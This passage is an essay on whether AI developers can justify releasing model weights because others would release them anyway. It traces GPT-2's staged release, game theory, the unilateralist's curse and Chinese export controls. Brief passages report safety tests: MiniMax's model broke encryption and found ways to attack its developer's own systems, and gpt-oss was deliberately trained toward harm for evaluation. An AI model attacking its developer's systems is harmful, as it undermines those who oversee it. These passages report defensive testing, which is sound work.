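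In May OpenAI published a version with 345 million parameters and called its approach "staged release". OpenAI said it based the decision partly on how likely others were to replicate and publish such models, and when. It judged that many groups could already train a model as capable as the 345-million version. OpenAI was thus itself applying a cautious form of the inevitability argument to each model size in turn.

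### Grover

The same month, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, announced a similar model called Grover. Some of them had first asked OpenAI for access to GPT-2. According to Rowan Zellers, the lead author, OpenAI offered them a demonstration of one of the smaller versions, without the weights or control over how the model picked its words. They could not do the research they wanted with that, so they built their own model in about two months and trained it on news articles.

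Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* that readers trusted Grover's propaganda more than propaganda written by people. The best detector of Grover's articles was based on Grover itself and told them from human-written ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best alternatives. They concluded that strong text generators should be public so that defenders could use them.

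When machine-written articles are rare, most of the articles that a detector with 92% accuracy flags will be by humans. Suppose that 10 articles in every 1,000 are machine-written and that the detector is wrong 8% of the time about both kinds. It will flag about 9 of the 10, but also about 79 articles by humans, so roughly nine in ten of its flags will be wrong. That August, OpenAI estimated that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. Grover therefore gave defenders a starting point, but it did not offset the risk of releasing the generator.

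Zellers told Shevlane that withholding such models was the biggest danger, because researchers would have no way to respond when an adversary built one. Even so, the team held back its largest generator at first, because some colleagues considered it dangerous and Zellers did not want to "rub people the wrong way". The team published the training code, the smaller generators and all the detectors, and it sent the largest model to researchers who asked by email. It vetted them mostly by searching for their names on Google. Grover's developers were thus both cooperating with OpenAI's delay and weakening it.

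### Leahy changes his mind

In June, Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate in Germany and later a founder of EleutherAI, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone talked him out of it. He had never used this kind of model before, and he had spent about 200 hours on the project. He told Shevlane that he had suspected OpenAI of hoarding information out of greed. GPT-2's reputation as dangerous had also attracted him, because "it was much cooler to do something scary".

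Leahy emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was talking to Jack Clark, who led its policy team, and to some of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark explained the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had in public, with examples from Russian disinformation about Crimea. This changed some of Leahy's views about the harm, but he still leaned towards release.

Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. Shlegeris admitted that publishing GPT-2 would probably do little harm, but he worried about how developers would treat later and far more powerful systems. If the field mocked or undercut anyone who paused over a safety worry, laboratories would learn to rush. Leahy agreed at once and decided not to publish. He did not want to become the "famous case" of the first person to break a norm of caution.

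Shlegeris's argument works even if someone else was about to release a copy, because it concerns the effect of Leahy's example on other developers, a side effect of the kind Glover described. The argument does require other people to notice the example, so it wouldn't apply to a student who refrained in private. Thousands of people were reading Leahy's posts.

Leahy's copy turned out to be poor. With OpenAI's help, he compared the two models on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word (lower is better), and published the results in an *Addendum* to his posts. On a set of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 18.67 and his model scored 43.79. On a test that requires understanding a long passage, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model scored 109.47. Leahy thought his model was probably less dangerous than even the small version OpenAI had published in February. He had used at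 least as much hardware as OpenAI, but his training setup differed in ways that mattered, and he had made beginner's mistakes in checking the results.

An announced replication is therefore weak evidence that an equivalent model exists. The faults in Leahy's model also mean that he gave up less than he thought by not publishing it. But he believed the faults were easy to fix, and Zellers thought another month and more money for data would have produced much better results. If Leahy had been harder to persuade, a good open copy might have appeared that summer.

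### The companies that waited

Several companies could have ended the delay too. Hugging Face was then developing a chatbot and was publicly committed to open source. It trained its own GPT-2 but wrote in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One of its staff told Shevlane that doing so would have been unfair to OpenAI, given how much Hugging Face had borrowed from it. The company also assumed that OpenAI would publish the model soon anyway. The inevitability argument uses that same belief to justify release, but Hugging Face took it as a reason to hold back, since it would lose little by waiting.

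The Israeli company AI21 thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news and doubted that anyone could suppress the technology. It still released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, out of respect for colleagues who had "thought hard about these issues". Researchers at Facebook and Harvard trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to study detection and did not publish it.

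In August the chip maker NVIDIA announced a model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of GPT-2. It did not release the weights, which the senior member of OpenAI attributed to fear of bad publicity. But it published code that solved the hard problem of training such a large model across many GPUs. Aaron Gokaslan, a student who was building his own copy of GPT-2, said that with this code and enough money a high-school student could train one. NVIDIA sells GPUs, so it had good commercial reasons to help other people train large models, but much less reason to give its own away.

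In November 2019, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot trained on Reddit conversations but left out a small piece of code that users needed to get replies from it. This was a mild obstacle, since other people had written substitutes and one of the researchers linked to them. In February 2020, Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion parameters and did not share the weights. Google had also withheld the weights of a large chatbot the month before, citing safety and bias. These decisions came too late to lengthen the 2019 delay, but they suggest that OpenAI's caution had some influence after GPT-2 was out.

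Shevlane thinks companies found it easier than universities did to hold back models. Companies review papers before publication, employ lawyers and policy staff who worry about the risks of release, and can give their researchers orders. After months of news coverage about dangerous text generators, releasing one could also hurt a company's reputation. This explanation is plausible, but some of the evidence is second-hand. The accounts of why NVIDIA and Microsoft withheld their largest models come from OpenAI's side, and Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers at Google, Microsoft and Facebook. A company may also withhold a model because it hopes to profit from it.

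On 20 August OpenAI released the second-largest version of GPT-2, with 774 million parameters. OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size model. It concluded that coordination is "difficult, but possible."

### Two students and half a million dollars

Two days later, Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published the weights of a full-size copy. They had wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get access to it. They had also sent technical questions to the researchers who built it and received no reply, though they never talked to OpenAI's policy team about their plan to publish. Their copy generally scored slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 and better than the version OpenAI had just released.

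In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues gave two main reasons for publishing their copy of GPT-2. The first was that such models were the best available means of detecting machine-written text, as Zellers had argued. The second was that their "replication efforts are not unique", since if two students with no experience of language modelling could copy GPT-2, a great many other people could too. This is the inevitability argument, and again it doesn't show that people who can build a model will release it. More than five groups had already built a copy, and none had released it.

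Gokaslan and Cohen adapted training code that Grover's developers had published, and kept most of its settings. Grover's developers were still holding back their own largest model, but sharing the code made it considerably easier for someone else to release a large model.

Three figures for the cost of OpenGPT-2 are in circulation, and they measure different things. A single training run used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which matches Howard's estimate. The whole project used about $500,000 worth, because the students trained ten models with small variations, of which the first was the best. They gave the larger figure in their post, but removed it as misleading after a reader asked whether "you can too" applied only to people with a spare $500,000. Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of the computing was wasted, and that a patient person could train one such model for under $10,000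 on slower equipment over more than a month.

The lower figures are fair estimates for somebody who already has a working method, but anyone without one must allow for failures. The students could not have known that their first attempt would be the best. Leahy used about $43,000 worth of computing, nearly the price of a full run, and got a model several times worse than GPT-2 on some tests. Building an equivalent for the first time in 2019 therefore probably cost between $50,000 and $500,000. A company could have afforded this, but few students could have paid it themselves.

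### Why Google paid

Google gave Leahy and the Brown students free computing through a programme that lets researchers use its TPUs, the AI chips it designs and rents out. Leahy had almost given up because the chips he had at first could not hold a model that large. When the programme's staff asked him for feedback, he mentioned what he was trying to do. They offered him a far more powerful machine, and he guessed that somebody at Google found the whole thing funny.

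Gokaslan had a more commercial explanation. Code for training a large model has to be written for a particular type of chip, and researchers who build on earlier work tend to use the same chips. For some months in 2019, a model like GPT-2 was much easier to train on Google's TPUs than on NVIDIA's GPUs. Every published copy advertised that advantage, and companies that wanted to build on one would have to pay Google. NVIDIA released its code in August, probably partly in response.

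The head of the Google programme's team agreed to help the Brown students but, after the publicity around Leahy, asked them to release their model quietly. According to Gokaslan, Google feared headlines about handing out "lots of dangerous compute". The students wrote in their post that Google's support was not an endorsement of their views.

Grover's developers used Google's cloud as well, and the Salesforce researchers who released a model that September thanked the same Google team for its help. The projects that threatened OpenAI's delay therefore look less independent than their number suggests. They had separate motives, but they all relied on Google's machines, and Google had a reason to encourage them. If Google had refused to help, the delay would probably have lasted longer. It is hard to tell how much longer, because other cloud companies also gave away credits and NVIDIA's code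 would soon have made NVIDIA's chips a practical alternative.

### The end of the delay

In September researchers at Salesforce, a business software company, released CTRL, which had 1.63 billion parameters and was slightly larger than GPT-2. They called it the largest language model publicly released so far. Users could also direct it more precisely than GPT-2 by choosing a type of text, such as a product review or a post from a Reddit forum about conspiracy theories. Critics of OpenAI had said that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be much use to propagandists, but this argument applied less well to CTRL.

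Salesforce's researchers defended the release in *CTRL* (2019) without saying that someone else would have done it. They appealed to scientific openness and argued that scientists' voluntary moratoriums had historically been an inadequate way to govern technologies with both good and bad uses. Before the release, they tried to imagine how people might misuse the model and asked experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, to review their plans. They also published a code of conduct, which they admitted had no legal force. They did not contact OpenAI's policy team. Salesforce's decision does not fit well with the theory that companies find restraint easier, since it released the model despite having lawyers, managers and outside advice.

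The Grover team published its largest generator the same month, explaining that several other large models were now public, so there was "little harm" in adding another. The inevitability argument is easiest to make when equivalent models already exist, as they did here. It was largely correct by then, but because the Brown students and others had released their own models instead of waiting.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November. It said it had kept to its original schedule, even though larger models were already available, to provide a complete test of staged release. The senior member of OpenAI admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. OpenAI also cited a Cornell University survey in which readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the 6.72 for the version already public.

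OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had not found them doing it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but not that any had done so. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat, and successful propaganda is designed to be hard to spot. A full-size open model had also existed for only about ten weeks. Still, the flood of fake text that many people feared in February had not appeared by November.

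### Did withholding fail?

One reading is that the episode supports the argument that someone else would have released the model anyway. Just over six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, two Brown students released an open model nearly as good, and OpenAI had no means of stopping them. The governments most likely to run large disinformation campaigns could have trained their own model at any point. Withholding GPT-2 also gave people reasons to copy it that they might not otherwise have had. The Grover team and the Brown students started their models partly because they could not study the original, and Leahy started his partly because it was forbidden. Giving researchers fuller access would have removed some of these motives but increased the risk of a leak.

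This reading is right that such a delay is fragile. It needed every capable group to hold back, and a single release was enough to end it, whatever the others thought (a problem known as the unilateralist's curse). But people who take the episode as proof that restraint is futile tend to treat the six-month delay as worthless, even though OpenAI had only ever claimed to be gaining time.

On the other reading, restraint worked better than anyone had reason to expect. Most of the groups known to have a model of this size waited, including some that thought OpenAI was wrong, though no law or contract required it. Shevlane calls the staged release "a partial success" and estimates that a malicious person would have had to wait 4 to 7 months to download a comparable model. The range seems to depend on what one counts, since Grover's largest model was available by email after less than four months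 to anyone with a believable name, while CTRL came out after seven.

This second reading better explains what happened between February and August, when the ability to build a copy spread quickly but releases did not follow. It is easy to overstate, though, because the companies were waiting for a release they expected within months. Their patience is weak evidence of how they would have behaved if OpenAI had meant to withhold the model for good. Some of them also published code that helped others, and as more groups became able to build a copy, it mattered less that most of them were cautious.

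It is harder to tell whether the delay was worthwhile than whether there was one. It probably prevented little harm, because people seem to have had little harmful use for GPT-2. During the delay, OpenAI worked with four outside institutions to study disinformation, extremism, bias and detection. It learned that reliable detection was much harder than the Grover results had suggested, but the research did not produce a working defence. The delay's more lasting effect may have been to set the precedent that Shlegeris and OpenAI cared about. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that some people in the field still recommended staged release four years later, although others had disputed it from the start.

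GPT-2's size was also unusual because it made the model too expensive for most students to copy with their own money but cheap enough for Google to sponsor several attempts as advertising. GPT-3 took at least ten times as much computing to train, and Google's free chips were not enough for EleutherAI to copy it.

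## Does the argument come true because developers believe it?

During the GPT-2 delay, companies' expectations of one another affected what they did. Hugging Face waited partly because it thought OpenAI would publish the model soon anyway. Expectations can also lead developers to publish. If every developer publishes because it expects the others to, they all turn out to be right, even though they might all have held back if they had expected restraint. One reply to the inevitability argument is therefore that it is a self-fulfilling prophecy, so it cannot justify any developer's decision to publish.

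In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) coined the term for a belief that starts out false but leads people to act in ways that make it true. He imagines a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, enough depositors believe it and queue to withdraw their money, and the bank fails within days. Whoever started the rumour can then cite the failure "as proof that he was right from the very beginning". Predictions about nature don't have this effect, and forecasting the return of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit.

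A self-fulfilling belief has to be false to begin with, so anyone who calls the inevitability argument self-fulfilling is claiming that the equivalent model would not have come out unless developers had expected it to. This claim about what would have happened otherwise needs evidence just as much as the inevitability argument does.

Even where the reply is correct, it doesn't show that each developer is making a mistake. A depositor who joins the queue once the run has started isn't foolish, because the bank is failing and his savings are at risk. But he can't say the bank would have failed whatever the depositors did. Likewise, a developer may be right that its rivals are about to publish, and its own release may add little harm. But if the rivals are publishing only because they expect it to publish, the developers are together causing the outcome each calls inevitable. Developers also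 have somewhat less excuse than depositors, because a depositor who stays out of the queue loses his own savings, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous model falls on people who had no say in releasing it.

### Two developers who would both rather wait

Belief alone can decide the outcome in a simple game. Two developers, A and B, have equivalent models, and each must choose whether to release the weights without knowing what the other will do. The numbers represent everything a developer cares about, including profits, reputation and any concern about misuse. A's result is listed first.

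| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A releases** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each developer does best if both hold back. A developer does worst if it holds back while its rival releases, since it loses users and the harm happens anyway.

Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. A can expect 3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p if it holds back, and 2 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p if it releases. Since 3p is greater than 1 + p only when p is greater than one half, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so, and release if it thinks B is less likely than that. B reasons the same way about A.

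This game has two stable outcomes. If both developers hold back, each gets 3, and one that switched to releasing would get 2. If both release, each gets 1, and one that switched to holding back would get 0. The models and motives are the same in both outcomes, and only the developers' expectations differ. When both release, each can truthfully say that the other would have released, but they could have had 3 each.

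Restraint becomes much harder as the number of developers grows. Suppose there are ten, and a single release removes the benefit of holding back for everyone else. A developer should then hold back only if it thinks there is a better than even chance that all nine others will. If the nine decide independently and are equally likely to hold back, each must be more than about 93% likely to do so, since 0.926⁹ is about one half. A developer who thinks each rival is 90% likely to hold back puts the chance that all nine will at 39%, and should release. All ten could therefore release even though each considers the others cautious.

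A defender of the inevitability argument could fairly say that a release is close enough to inevitable if preventing it requires ten companies to trust one another that much. But the 93% figure assumes that the developers decide independently, and they often don't. They read the same news, face some of the same laws and hear one another's promises. If one public event, such as a new law, makes all nine rivals likely to hold back, the chance that they all do can be nearly as high as the chance that a particular one does.

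The game also understates the case for restraint because everyone in it must choose at once. A real developer can keep a finished model ready and publish it as soon as a rival publishes. Suppose it then gets 0.8 instead of 0, because it loses only a few weeks. Holding back now gives 3p + 0.8 × (1 − p), which is the better choice whenever p is above one sixth, or about 17%. With ten developers, each rival needs to be about 82% likely to hold back instead of 93%. A company that says it must release now because others might do so soon is usually overstating what it would lose by waiting.

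### When trust would not help

Now suppose the only open model attracts so many users that a lone releaser gets 4 instead of 2. If B holds back, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by holding back. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by holding back. Whatever B does, A does better by releasing, and the same is true of B. So they both release and get 1 each, although they would both have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back.

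Belief has no influence here, since A would release even if it were certain that B would hold back. Changing the incentives would help. If a law or contract imposed a penalty worth more than 1 on every releaser, holding back would be better whatever the other developer did. A smaller change might also work if the developers trusted each other. For example, if the reward for releasing alone fell from 4 to 2.5, each developer's best choice would again depend on what it expected the other to do, though it would now need to think the other at least 67% likely to hold back before doing so itself.

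Expectations also stop mattering if somebody is going to release regardless. Suppose the original game, in which a lone releaser gets 2, also has a third developer who will release no matter what the other two do. A and B can no longer get 3. Each now gets 1 by releasing and 0 by holding back, so each releases. Their prediction that someone else would release is true, but like the forecast about the comet, it would have been true even if neither of them had believed it.

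Such a developer makes the prediction true only if it can build an equivalent model, and only from the date it can publish one. If it is eight months behind, A and B still decide whether the world has an open model during those eight months. The existence of an enthusiast without enough chips to train a model does not support the argument.

### How to tell the cases apart

"They would have released it anyway" can be true in all three situations, and the record of who released what will look much the same in each. The situations differ in what the developers would have done under other conditions. Two questions help to show this difference.

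The first is whether a developer would still release if it were sure that all the others would hold back. If it would not, its decision depends on what it expects the others to do, and the self-fulfilling reply applies to it. Better information can then be enough to make it hold back. Each developer could promise to hold back as long as the others do, and nobody would have to police the promise closely, because a developer who broke it would get 2 instead of 3.

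If the developer would release even then, the next question is whether it would accept an enforceable agreement that bound everyone. A developer that would accept has incentives to release even though it would prefer that nobody did. It can't fairly be blamed for distrusting a voluntary promise, since its rivals would gain by breaking one. But its excuse for releasing is also a reason to support a rule that would stop everybody, and if it opposes such a rule, the excuse may not be sincere. This applies only if the rule covers everybody, so an American company could consistently oppose an American law and support a worldwide treaty.

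A developer that would refuse even an agreement binding everyone wants the model to be public and will publish it if it can. Others can try to change its mind, limit its access to chips or prepare for the release, but they can't solve the problem by trusting one another more. For these others, the inevitability argument is correct as a prediction, and the remaining disputes are about the length of the delay and the moral questions that Glover and Parfit raised.

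Real groups of developers can include all of these types. To its hesitant rivals, a company that gains by being the only open developer is as certain to release as someone who believes in openness on principle. One such company can therefore be enough to make the prediction true for everyone else.

### Why developers have released their models

Merton's essay also shows how to test for a self-fulfilling prophecy. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions, saying that they broke strikes. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers who were unemployed and excluded from the unions took jobs offered by employers whose workers were on strike. In industries where unions later admitted them, Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared. Merton concludes that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking. A similar test for AI would be to check whether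 developers held back when they had good reason to expect others to do so.

The two years after GPT-3 come fairly close. OpenAI kept the model's weights private, and apparently no developer of a comparable model gave outsiders direct access to its weights until May 2022. Anyone who would release a model only because others were going to had little reason to do so. Yet EleutherAI spent much of this time working on an open replication of GPT-3. In May 2022 Meta shared the weights of OPT-175B, a model of GPT-3's size, with researchers, and later that year BigScience, an international research collaboration, published a similar model called BLOOM.

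These developers released their models largely because others had not. Meta's researchers complained that restricted access was holding back work on bias and toxicity in language models. BigScience wanted more than a few industrial laboratories to be able to make full use of such models. OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-3 closed helped cause these releases, and a mistaken belief that someone else was about to publish cannot explain them.

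Like the copies of GPT-2, these releases partly support the inevitability argument. But the reaction took almost two years, and it depended on someone who could afford to train the model and sympathised with researchers who could not. Such help can end if the leading developers get too far ahead, or if the sympathisers decide the models are too dangerous to publish.

Reactive releases also show that the prediction can defeat itself. A volunteer group that wants an open model to exist has less reason to spend two years building one if it believes a large company will publish one next month. Merton calls a prediction that prevents its own fulfilment a "suicidal prophecy". So the belief that someone else will release a model makes some developers more likely to release one and others less likely, and the first effect is not necessarily larger.

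Commercial motives are more mixed. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compared major language models on a widely used benchmark. Developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release a model openly for each additional 10 points, out of 100, that it scored above the best existing open model. For-profit organisations were less likely than others to release their models openly, but among them the largest technology companies were the most open. In Habibi's theory, a company that publishes a model gives up income from selling access but can build outsiders' improvements into its own products. Under this theory, the companies most likely to publish have a substantial share, but not a majority, of the products that could use the model.

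This gives the self-fulfilling reply a plausible commercial mechanism. Once a rival publishes something nearly as good, a company can't charge as much for its closed model, so it has less to lose by publishing. If it expects the rival to publish next month, it may as well publish now and get the attention. However, Habibi measured each model's lead over open models that already existed, not over those its developer expected. The correlation might also arise because the most capable laboratories had built their businesses on selling access from the start. In Habibi's theoretical model, good open models make smaller firms less likely to develop new ones, so a release can reduce the number of other developers who might have released one.

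For Chinese developers, publishing seems to be a way to win customers. According to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, they hope open models will increase their market share and let them sell cloud and support services to companies that build on the models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the American Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements and the improvements attract more users. By then, developers had built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Open models bring in little direct income. By Krikorian's figures, they do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4% of the money, so most of the reward must come from elsewhere, such as cloud services or a larger market share later.

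A developer with this strategy would probably be glad to have the only open model, because all the users who wanted one would come to it. This suggests the version of the game in which a lone releaser gets 4, or a developer who will release regardless, rather than the version in which trust is enough. The evidence is indirect, because these accounts describe what companies do while their rivals are also publishing, and nobody has observed what Alibaba would do if DeepSeek and Moonshot stopped.

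Companies' statements about their own motives are not much help. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, sees self-interest on every side of the debate. Open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, Nvidia gains when many separate customers train models, and academics such as Artzi, a professor at Cornell, need open models for their research. A company with good commercial reasons to publish a model can easily add that someone else would have done so anyway, so the statement is weak evidence that this belief affected the decision.

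Artzi also points out that someone has to pay for the hardware and energy that training requires. Some American companies accuse open developers of distillation, training a model on the outputs of another company's model. If the accusations are true, Artzi argues, the open developers are largely relying on work that the closed companies paid for. They would then be less independent than the inevitability argument assumes, and a leader that prevented distillation could lengthen the delay. Artzi acknowledges that others doubt the accusations.

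### "If American firms do not, Chinese firms will"

In Washington, people who argue that someone else will release a model anyway usually mean a Chinese developer. R Street, a free-market think tank, makes this case well in *Model Panic*. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department shut down access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide for 18 days because of concerns about cyberattacks. The next day, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM 5.2, which anyone could download free. R Street puts it within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. It argues that developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi will use whatever is available rather than wait for Washington to settle its policy.

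R Street adds that dangerous abilities spread even if particular models do not. Within weeks after Anthropic restricted Mythos to a small group of organisations, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same software by combining older open models. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because finding flaws may be easier in software where Mythos had already found some. Still, it suggests that a government that controls one model may not control the spread of that model's abilities.

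The timing of GLM 5.2 helps R Street's case in a way R Street doesn't mention. Large models take a long time to train, so Zhipu must have been developing GLM 5.2 well before the shutdown. More generally, Zhipu, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba published powerful models while the leading American laboratories kept their best ones closed. The Chinese companies evidently weren't waiting for an American company to go first, and an expectation that OpenAI or Anthropic would publish can't explain what they did. In the summer of 2026, the prediction that Chinese companies would publish strong models was true.

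The implications for American companies are less clear. The June shutdown cut off models that Anthropic was offering as a service. It doesn't show what happens when an American company keeps a model's weights but continues to sell access, which is usually enough for a developer in Nairobi. The episode is therefore a good argument for reliable access to American models, but a much weaker one for publishing their weights. An American open model might still win users who need to run a model on their own machines, and it might make some Chinese releases less rewarding. Those possible effects are the best reason for an American release on these grounds, but their size depends on how many users would switch.

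American decisions also helped produce the Chinese strategy. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes two shocks in late 2022: the American government restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November. As Chinese laboratories hurried to develop their own models, open-weight models quickly became central to their efforts. As with BLOOM, this looks more like a reaction to a closed leader than a belief that the leader was about to publish.

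Talk of a race can also be self-fulfilling. In one of Merton's examples, two nations believe that war between them is inevitable. Each treats the other's moves as offensive and its own as defensive, both build up weapons, and the expectation of war helps bring it about. Something similar may be happening in AI. Krikorian describes an American bet on control and a Chinese bet on wide adoption, and each side can easily read the other's choice as an attempt to dominate. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the abilities of Mythos worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions. R Street rejects the idea that openness is Chinese and closure American, calling them "choices made in engineering and distribution, not national allegiances". Race talk probably has more effect on how fast both countries build such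 models than on whether Chinese companies publish the weights, since those companies have commercial reasons to publish anyway.

### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government can stop Chinese companies from releasing models, though the national version of the argument treats their releases as certain. In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Companies had to register transfers of the listed technologies from that day, although the draft was open for public comment until 15 November.

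The draft is lenient on open release. Companies that want to open-source AI technology would get automatic licences more or less as soon as they applied, the commerce ministry explained in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), from the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻. Technology that is already public, through open release or academic papers, would fall outside the controls, and AsiaOne notes that access through an API would too. The ministry said it wanted to encourage open source and international cooperation.

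But the ministry also wants to keep dangerous technology away from hostile groups. It proposes to ban exports of AI technology that generates and alters malicious code, and to restrict exports of technology that helps find flaws in software. These aims conflict when a general-purpose model is good at both, because anyone can download open weights, including hostile groups. A lawyer quoted in 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account linked to state television, says companies could not export banned technology at all. Neither explanation makes clear when a general-purpose model's skill at writing malware would bring it under the ban.

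According to the commentary, the draft's thresholds include training with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, having more than 2 trillion parameters, and ranking among the world's ten most capable models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold. The commentary also states that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered, then released models openly and licensed them abroad. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, repeats this from state media, so it is not independent confirmation. If the account is accurate, the government was allowing releases in October, but it had also begun to learn of them in advance and would soon have a legal way to stop some of them.

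At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, leaders of Chinese laboratories said the government was not pressing them to close their models, even as news reports said it was considering restrictions, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Asia Society thinks their agreement on open weights may be less durable than they believe. R Street also concedes that Beijing may restrict access, and concludes that an open American alternative would then matter even more. But if Beijing did stop these releases, American companies could no longer say that a Chinese company would have published the model anyway, and would have to defend their own releases by their benefits instead.

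By early December, some Chinese companies seemed to be holding back voluntarily. In *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, Ma (2026) writes that MiniMax had left some abilities out of the public version of its new model, M4, and would offer them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. In MiniMax's tests, the model had broken published encryption schemes and found ways to attack the company's own systems. Ma also writes that DeepSeek had adopted stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. A state newspaper has an interest in presenting Chinese companies as responsible, and the companies may also have commercial reasons for holding back.

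If the account is right, the prediction that Chinese companies will release whatever American companies withhold is least reliable for the most dangerous abilities. For those abilities, the prediction could also become self-fulfilling. If an American company believed a Chinese company was about to publish a model with the abilities MiniMax had withheld, and published one first, MiniMax would lose much of its reason for restraint. If MiniMax then published too, the American company would seem to have been right. Officials in the two countries do have a way to learn more about each other's intentions, because in September their governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

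## Does the argument overlook the unilateralist's curse?

Harmful releases can also happen too often when developers all mean well and never think about their rivals. Each makes an honest judgement about whether to release a model, but some are too optimistic, and only one of them has to release it for the harm to occur. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. The curse makes it more likely that someone else will release a model, but weakens the conclusion that releasing it is therefore acceptable.

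One of their historical examples contains an early version of the inevitability argument. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium releases more neutrons than it uses, so a chain reaction might cause an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. At first he vowed to tell nobody, and others may well have done the same. When war broke out, he decided the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's own bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the bomb, believing he had overestimated the German threat.

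### How one optimist decides for everyone

Suppose that N developers have equivalent models and any one of them can release. Let V* be the true value of a release to everyone it affects, which is positive if the release does more good than harm. Nobody knows V*, so each developer estimates it as V* + d, where d is a random error that is equally likely to be positive or negative and is independent of the other developers' errors. Each developer releases its model if its estimate is above zero.

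Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no greater than x. If V* is −1, a developer releases only if its error is greater than 1, so it holds back with probability F(1). In general it holds back with probability F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, all N developers hold back with probability F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one releases is therefore

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

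If the errors follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve in which about two-thirds of values fall between −1 and 1, then F(1) is about 0.84. If V* is −1, a single developer has a 16% chance of releasing by mistake. With four developers, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50%.

| Number of developers | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
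| 4 | 77% | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |

Developers in a group of ten are no worse at judging than a lone developer. The average of their estimates would probably be close to −1, but the release depends on the highest estimate, which is on average about 1.5 above the truth. Good releases don't have this problem. If V* is +1, a group of five developers would fail to release the model only if all five were too pessimistic, and the chance of that is about one in 10,000.

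An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) proved that the probability of someone releasing a harmful model approaches certainty as the number of people able to release it grows. The only exception is when errors in judging the release have a maximum size and the release is so harmful that even the largest error could not make it look good. If people were generally pessimistic about releasing, the probability would usually still rise, but more slowly.

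Better testing helps by reducing the errors. If developers halved their typical error, the chance that at least one of five would release a model with a V* of −1 would fall from 58% to 11%. Some developers do test carefully. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a policy of assessing both the model and society's readiness for it, then choosing the most open option that the evidence supports. But if ten companies each applied this policy separately, the most optimistic of their ten assessments would still determine how openly such a model was released.

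Developers do mostly make release decisions separately. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight AI, found no commonly adopted standards for when to release an advanced model. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, gives an example from 2025. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra safety tests, in which it deliberately trained the model to do harmful things. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations, so outsiders had to trust their judgment of the risks, which may have been correct.

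### Raising the bar

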